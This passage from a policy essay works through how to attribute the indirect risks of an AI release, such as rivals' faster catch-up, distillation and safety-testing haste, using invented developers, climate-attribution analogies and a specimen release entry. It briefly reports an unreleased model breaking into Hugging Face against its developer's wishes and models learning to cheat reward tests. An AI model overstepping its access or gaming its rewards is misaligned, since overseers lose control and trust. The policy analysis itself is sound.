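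| Market share, if nobody knows which copy the criminal used | Nothing | In proportion to use of its model | In proportion to use of its model |
| Asbestos rule | A cause | A cause | A cause |

The three numerical methods assign the most responsibility to Alder, the only developer that used safeguards, because they measure how much the harm depended on each company. Many people would find that unjust, and weighting the shares by culpability can correct it. If Birch and Cedar are each four times as culpable as Alder, Alder's share falls to about 2.9 and theirs rise to about 3.6 each. The result then depends more on the choice of weights than on the causal analysis.

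Even a perfect division of responsibility might not determine who pays. Under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American law, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. If Cedar were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could collect all 10 from Alder, provided Alder was liable at all. Alder could then try to recover Cedar's share from Cedar.

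### Tracing heat damage to single oil companies

Climate scientists have gone furthest in linking one company's conduct to a harm with many contributors. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the worldwide economic losses from extreme heat that each of 111 fossil fuel producers caused between 1991 and 2020. They worked in four steps:

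1. They took each company's emissions from a public database, including emissions from customers who burned its fuel.
2. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's. The difference was that company's contribution to global warming. Chevron's was about 0.025°C in 2020.
3. They converted global warming into local changes in the temperature of the year's five hottest days.
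4. They applied an estimate, based on past data, of how such heat affects economic growth in warmer and cooler regions.

For Chevron the result was $1.98 trillion in losses, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

The but-for test, which removes one company at a time, gives nearly the right total here. The separate figures for the five largest emitters add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five together gives about $9 trillion. The test should give totals that are too high or too low, but these losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's total since 1850, and there is no threshold beyond which one more tonne does nothing. Parfit's 1988 draft distinguishes cases where every extra act has the same effect from cases where extra acts stop mattering. A demonstration is closer to the second kind, because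 once Alder has shown Birch that automated hacking works, Birch has much less to learn from another company's launch.

AI also lacks most of the other conditions for dividing responsibility this way. Nobody keeps a public record of who demonstrated what to whom, although developers' logs provide a partial record of distillation. There is also no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emitted it, whereas one AI launch may reorganize an industry and another may go unnoticed. Researchers can rerun a climate model without Chevron's emissions, but they can't rerun the AI industry without Alder. Economists estimated the cost of heat using data from many regions and years, but severe AI incidents are too rare to support a similar estimate.

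The climate study also doesn't estimate how much more oil other companies would have sold if Chevron had produced none, because Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant. Their figure measures the damage from Chevron's emissions, but not how much less damage there would have been without Chevron. For an AI developer, the most important question is how much rivals would have done in its place.

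The starting date makes a large difference to the losses attributed to a company's emissions. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Anyone adding up an AI developer's influence on its rivals also has to choose a starting date. For OpenAI, one defensible choice is early 2023, when it published its forecasters' views on acceleration.

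Single events are also harder to attribute than totals over decades. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the estimated economic effect attributed to Chevron ranges from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The effect of one launch will probably be at least as hard to estimate, even where a developer's influence over several years is clear.

Attribution has had little success in court so far. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and none of those had led to liability damages. Courts are therefore unlikely to assign AI developers precise shares of responsibility soon. Attribution estimates are more useful for deciding what to release and for checking what companies report.

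### When every developer reports the same harm

The timing example shows how much double counting matters when Alder and Birch both report the harm through Birch's model. The risk is 0.1% if only Alder releases a model, 2.0% if only Birch does, and 2.6% if both do, because Birch's model then arrives three months sooner.

| | Alder | Birch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that depends on the company's own release | 0.6 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
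| Direct risk from the company's own model | 0.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Shapley share | 0.35 points | 2.25 points | 2.6 points |

The first row adds up to 3.1 because it includes 0.5 points twice, once for each company, since either could prevent them by holding back. Each figure is right for that company's own decision, but their sum isn't the total risk.

A regulator who wants the total risk can add up the direct risks instead. Except for attacks that combine two developers' models, nearly every harm comes through one developer's model and is counted once. Climate accounts overlap in the same way. Callahan and Mankin attribute to Chevron the emissions from fuel that its customers burned, and an airline could report some of those emissions as its own.

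If every developer reported only its Shapley share, the shares would add up correctly but would be a bad guide to decisions. Suppose Alder's release would add 0.6 points of risk but also help defenders enough to remove 0.5 points elsewhere. The release looks beneficial if that reduction is compared with Alder's share of 0.35, but it would raise total risk by 0.1 points. A share can also overstate the effect of a release. When either of two models is enough for an attack, Alder's share is 5 points, but if Birch is certain to release, Alder prevents nothing by holding back alone.

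Developers could show the overlap by labeling each indirect effect with the company whose model would do the harm. A reader could then match the 0.5 points in Alder's report with part of the 2.5 points in Birch's. Benefits need the same label, or Alder and Birch may both take full credit when Elm adopts a classifier.

Undercounting is harder to notice. If either model would be enough for an attack and each company treats the other's release as certain, both report zero, and the total omits the 10. Callahan and Mankin estimated losses for groups of companies as well as single ones. A regulator could similarly ask AI developers to estimate the risk if neither Alder nor Birch released its model.

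## Writing the result into a release decision

An estimate of indirect effects can influence a release only if the people deciding get it before the launch, in a form they can compare with the direct risk. A page or two is enough. The entry should give:

- the channels the assessor considered, including any left without an estimate;
- the baseline, meaning what the developer and its rivals would do if there were no launch;
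- the shift in rivals' timing, as a range;
- how confident the assessor is, and why;
- the evidence that would change the estimate;
- which option the estimate favors, and by how much.

### Counting each month once

Several channels can save a rival the same work. Suppose Cedar would save two months just by learning from Alder's launch that automated hacking works. Training on Alder's answers would by itself save two and a half months, and using Alder's model to debug training code would save one. These add up to 5.5 months, but that total counts some time twice, because either the news or the answers would steer Cedar away from some of the same failed methods. The assessor should estimate one pair of dates that takes every channel into account. If Cedar would get the capability in month 10 with the launch and month 14 without it, the shift is four months.

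Adding up the months by which a launch speeds up each rival can also overstate the risk, because most attackers need only one weakly guarded model. If the launch brings Birch's model forward from month 12 to month 9 and Cedar's forward by four months, the total is seven months, or about 1.2 percentage points of extra risk at a 2% yearly chance of a severe incident. But the first weakly guarded model arrives only three months earlier, so the extra risk is about 0.5 points, or slightly more if some attackers can use Cedar's model but not Birch's.

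The easiest way to avoid both mistakes is to ask forecasters when *any* developer with weak safeguards will match Alder's model, first assuming a launch and then assuming none. Their answers already include the effect of extra investment. Only haste needs to be assessed separately, because a developer that skips tests releases a more dangerous model as well as releasing it earlier.

The combined dates also show what blocking one channel would achieve. If Alder stopped all copying, Cedar would arrive later, but Birch would still arrive in month 9 and the total would hardly change. Blocking Cedar would mostly help if Birch were slower than expected.

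### A specimen entry

Alder has three options for its hacking model. It can withhold the model and announce nothing, launch it publicly in January, or give it confidentially to 40 suppliers of hospital software in January and launch it publicly in April. All the figures below are invented, and month 0 is January.

| | Locked away | Public launch in January | Suppliers first, public launch in April |
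|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly guarded rival model | Month 12 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
| Hospitals finish their repairs | Month 24 | Month 23 | Month 22 |
| Months of danger | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Risk through that rival model | 2.00% | 2.33% | 2.00% |
| Risk from Elm's shorter tests | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alder's direct risk | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Total | 2.00% | 2.53% | 2.20% |

Alder's entry could then look like this:

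| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Channels with an estimate | Demonstration effect, imitation, distillation, use of our model as a tool, and investment, all through the date of the first weakly guarded rival model. Haste, through Elm's tests. |
| Channels without an estimate | Elm's earlier launch, because Elm's safeguards are about as good as ours. New regulation, because we found no evidence that any legislature would react. |
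| Baseline | We lock the model away, and rivals follow the plans they had in December. |
| Shift in rivals' timing | January launch: 0 to 6 months, average 3. April launch: 0 to 4 months, average 2. |
| Added risk across that range | January launch: 0.03 to 1.03 points, average 0.53. April launch: −0.13 to 0.53 points, average 0.20. |
| Confidence | Low for the shift, because two of our eight forecasters expected none. Moderate for haste, because Elm cut its tests after two of our last three launches. |
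| Evidence that would change the estimate | Dated records showing that Birch started its project before our launch was known. A trial showing that suppliers repair flaws no faster with early access. |
| Bearing on the decision | We agreed in November to accept a three-month delay if it avoids at least 0.2 points. The April launch avoids 0.33, so we choose it over January. We would launch in January if the average shift were under 18 days, or if early access didn't speed up repairs. |

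Alder can still rank the two launches even though their ranges overlap. A strong reaction from Birch makes both launches worse, so Alder should compare them under the same assumption about Birch. The April launch is then better by 0.17 to 0.5 points across the whole range of assumptions.

Locking the model away still has the lowest risk. Alder therefore has to argue that the benefits of the April launch justify 0.2 points of extra risk, and the board should see that argument next to the entry.

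### Whether faster progress is harmful

The specimen treats Birch's earlier arrival as a harm, which is reasonable for a hacking model with weak safeguards. A launch may also speed up AI in general, and it is less clear whether that does harm or good. In its February report, Anthropic lists three ways acceleration may increase risk and three ways it may reduce it.

A launch that speeds up AI progress may leave researchers less time with models that are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet very dangerous. This stage gets shorter if progress speeds up partway through it, for example because investors have paid for more chips. If every developer instead reaches every stage three months sooner, the stage is as long as before, but researchers have less time to prepare for it.

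Developers also get less time to improve their safeguards through trial and error. That matters if they would have used the time well, as Elm would have with its ten extra weeks of tests. Governments get less time to understand and regulate AI. That loss is large if a good law is due to take effect in month 10, but small if no legislature is working on one.

On the other side, speed may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, but this depends on who speeds up. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying. If it is right, a launch that those companies can distill may narrow the lead. After Mythos Preview, the open-weight developers seem to have sped up about as much as the leader, which would leave the gap roughly unchanged. The argument also assumes that whoever holds the lead will use it to reduce risk rather than just to move faster.

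Anthropic argues that speed favors today's training methods over more dangerous ones. This argument applies to a single launch only if delaying it by a few months would have let the more dangerous methods take over. Today's methods may also look less reassuring than they did in February. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, as a main cause of recent progress. More capable models also get better at cheating to earn those rewards.

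The last argument for speed is that it avoids a surplus of chips that a later advance could use all at once. This holds only if chipmakers keep expanding while developers slow down. But investors buy chips partly because of AI launches, so the launch might add to the surplus.

Anthropic has since moved toward favoring a slower pace. In June, its research arm argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI capabilities improve so that risk prevention can keep up. He still thinks not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. But if Anthropic's next risk report repeats that the effect of acceleration "isn't obvious", it should explain how that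 fits with the essay.

An entry should record how many months a launch would speed up the field separately from whether that speedup is harmful. Suppose four reviewers agree that a launch would speed up the whole field by one month, but two think this adds 0.2 points of risk and two think it removes 0.2. The average is zero, even though each reviewer expects the launch to change the risk. The entry should list all four answers with the assumption behind each, such as "adds 0.2, because I expect a licensing law next year".

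The board can then look for an option that does well on both views. Early access for hospital suppliers probably does, because people on both sides want the hospitals repaired. General arguments for speed don't justify every kind of acceleration, so someone who wants democracies to build advanced AI soon can still want Cedar's unguarded hacking model to arrive late.

### Choices and what they cost

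Delaying a release can reduce the demonstration effect and haste, provided the news doesn't leak. But the developer loses sales, customers go without a useful product, and defenders lose time unless the developer warns them privately.

The effect of a delay depends on which stage the developer delays. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for a recent model so it could improve security. Delaying pre-training postpones the capability itself, along with any help the model would give Anthropic's own researchers, whereas delaying the launch postpones only what outsiders can learn and use.

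Developers often reply that a rival would take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". This objection is stronger against halting development than against holding a finished model for three months while research continues.

**Quieter publicity** is easier, but it does little if anyone can try the model, as OpenAI suspected in 2023. Even safety documents attract attention. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) interprets Anthropic's August risk report as a signal to investors, before its share sale, that the company was still at the frontier. Alder could reduce this effect by publishing whether its model crossed a threshold and giving the exact scores only to a regulator or reviewer, but the public would then have less evidence to check Alder's conclusion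 against.

**Restricted access** prevents most distillation and gives defenders a head start, though rivals still learn that the model exists. The restriction becomes less useful as rivals catch up. In August, Mythos 5 was still available by invitation only, while the freely available GLM-5.3 was equally capable, according to ai.rud.is.

The lost sales may be smaller than they look. Citing data from the corporate card company Ramp, 吕 reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, because businesses were using cheaper models for much of their work. A less visible drawback is that the developer chooses who gets protection first. Alder's 40 suppliers might serve the large hospitals and leave the small ones exposed for another three months.

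A developer can also **withhold reasoning or methods**. Hiding the model's reasoning makes distillation harder but gives honest users less to check. Withholding methods slows imitation but can also stop rivals from adopting better safeguards. Anthropic publishes most of its research on longer-term safety, and a rule against publishing anything useful to a competitor would keep much of that research private. Alder could adopt a narrower rule and publish how its classifiers work, but not how it trained the model to hack.

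The most drastic choice short of not building the model is **internal use only**. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for their own staff. That would prevent nearly all distillation, but the models could still show rivals what is possible. For example, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and rivals heard about it at the same time as everyone else.

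Internal use doesn't remove direct risk either. Someone could still steal the model, or it could act against its developer's wishes, as the unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The company also keeps the benefit of the model for its own research. If the model makes Alder's researchers 20% faster, they finish a year's work in ten months, and Alder's next model arrives sooner. Meanwhile, outsiders can't study the current model or prepare for what it can do. An entry should therefore compare internal use with not using the model at all, as well as with a public launch.

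### Anthropic's decision on Model 2

Model 2 is an example of how easily readers can credit a developer with reasons it never gave. The August risk report, as quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, describes the model as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". It scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz puts that at roughly a month of progress, but suspects that this understates the model's capability.

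The lead was larger on CoBench, which uses 449 real problems from Anthropic's research to test how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, still well below the 85% or more that Anthropic would expect from a full replacement for its technical staff, according to 吕.

Anthropic told Axios that it isn't releasing Model 2 because it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and this is one of them. The report says only that Anthropic doesn't "currently" plan an external release, so the company could still change its mind. Staff use the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic tasks.

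Other explanations are guesses. Mowshowitz offers several, including danger and acceleration, but only as possibilities. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), states as fact that Anthropic withheld Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in the same report, but it didn't give Axios that as the reason for withholding the model.

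The public evidence doesn't support crediting Anthropic with withholding Model 2 to avoid acceleration. An assessor can still estimate the decision's effect without knowing the motive. Rivals couldn't distill Model 2, but they could try to distill Fable 5, which was only slightly less capable overall, so the decision probably didn't delay them much. Heavy internal use may have sped up Anthropic's next models. An analyst who spoke to Axios thought that continuing without an internal pause would most likely make Anthropic the first to reach artificial general intelligence.

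### Objections to counting indirect effects

Anthropic already publishes very uncertain numbers for threats it takes seriously, so uncertainty alone is no reason to withhold these. In its August report, it put the chance of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapons at up to 1 in 50 per decade and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000, according to Mowshowitz. The high figure is 400 times the low one, while Alder's range for Birch runs from zero to six months. Leaving the effect out would amount to estimating it at zero, as it did with ethanol's effect on land use.

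Readers may still quote the average and forget the range. Scoring the forecasts afterwards would help them judge how much to trust the average. A common measure, the **Brier score**, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Birch catches up by month 9, a forecaster who gave that a 70% chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

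Alder can score only the forecasts for launches that happen, but over several models it will launch some promptly and delay others, so it can eventually test its forecasts for both prompt and delayed launches. With only a few launches a year, it will need a long time to tell forecasting skill from luck.

The objection that a developer will find in its own favor is harder to answer. Alder chooses the forecasters, knows which answer would allow the launch, and profits if it launches. It helps to agree on the decision rule beforehand and to let an outside reviewer choose the forecasters and write the questions.

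Reviewers sometimes disagree with developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report's argument does not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A reviewer could catch the same kind of gap in an entry about rivals.

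The terms of a review matter as much as who conducts it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the review of automated research, METR had extensive other data and the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR published that review on November 5, almost twelve weeks after the risk report. This is useful for the next release decision, but a review has to finish before a launch to inform the decision about that launch.

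Counting indirect effects could also give developers an excuse for secrecy. Alder might hide an embarrassing safety failure by arguing that the details would help Birch. Some secrecy is reasonable. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public August report so that they wouldn't reach search engines or training data. Alder should be able to withhold a method because it would help Birch, but it should still have to disclose that something went wrong. The best safeguard is to require Alder to publish a list of what it withheld and why, and to show the full text to a reviewer who can publicly disagree.

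Collusion is a separate danger. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if they say the delay is for safety, and customers may pay more for worse products. Alder doesn't need such an agreement to write its entry. It can estimate Birch's plans from public sources and independent forecasters, without asking Birch's managers for their launch dates. If Alder finds that only a joint delay would help, it should take that finding to a government, which can decide whether to permit or require one. The entry should also list the loss of competition as a harm, because a company that wants to hold back its rivals will otherwise find it easy to claim it is acting for safety.

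The method seems to penalize the company that releases first. Alder's entry includes a large demonstration effect because Alder is first, while Birch can release a copy with weaker safeguards and report almost none. If companies respond by trying to be second, the least careful one may end up going first.

A properly chosen baseline deals with part of this problem. If Birch would launch a weakly guarded model soon anyway, Alder's entry should show that holding back gains little time. Alder can also claim credit for warning defenders, which a follower can rarely do. Birch has indirect effects to report too, especially if it publishes its weights for others to build on. But if Alder is far ahead, its launch changes more than Birch's would, so a larger figure is correct, though it needn't mean that Alder is more to blame.

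### Signs of a bad entry

A reader who has only the finished entry can look for these signs:

- It counts benefits that come through other people's choices but not harms. In its February report, for example, Anthropic mentions that over 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in 28 days, but gives no figure for acceleration.
- Rivals' models arrive on the same dates whether or not the developer launches.
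- The total is the sum of the months for each channel or each rival.
- The only alternative to the planned launch is stopping all development, which makes almost any launch look reasonable.
- The developer expects rivals to copy its safeguards quickly and its capabilities slowly, with no evidence for the difference.
- The estimate has a wide range, but the decision would be the same at both ends and the developer doesn't explain why.
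- The developer wrote the decision rule after it saw the estimate, or gives no date for either.
- The last entry's forecasts have come due, and the new entry doesn't mention how they turned out.
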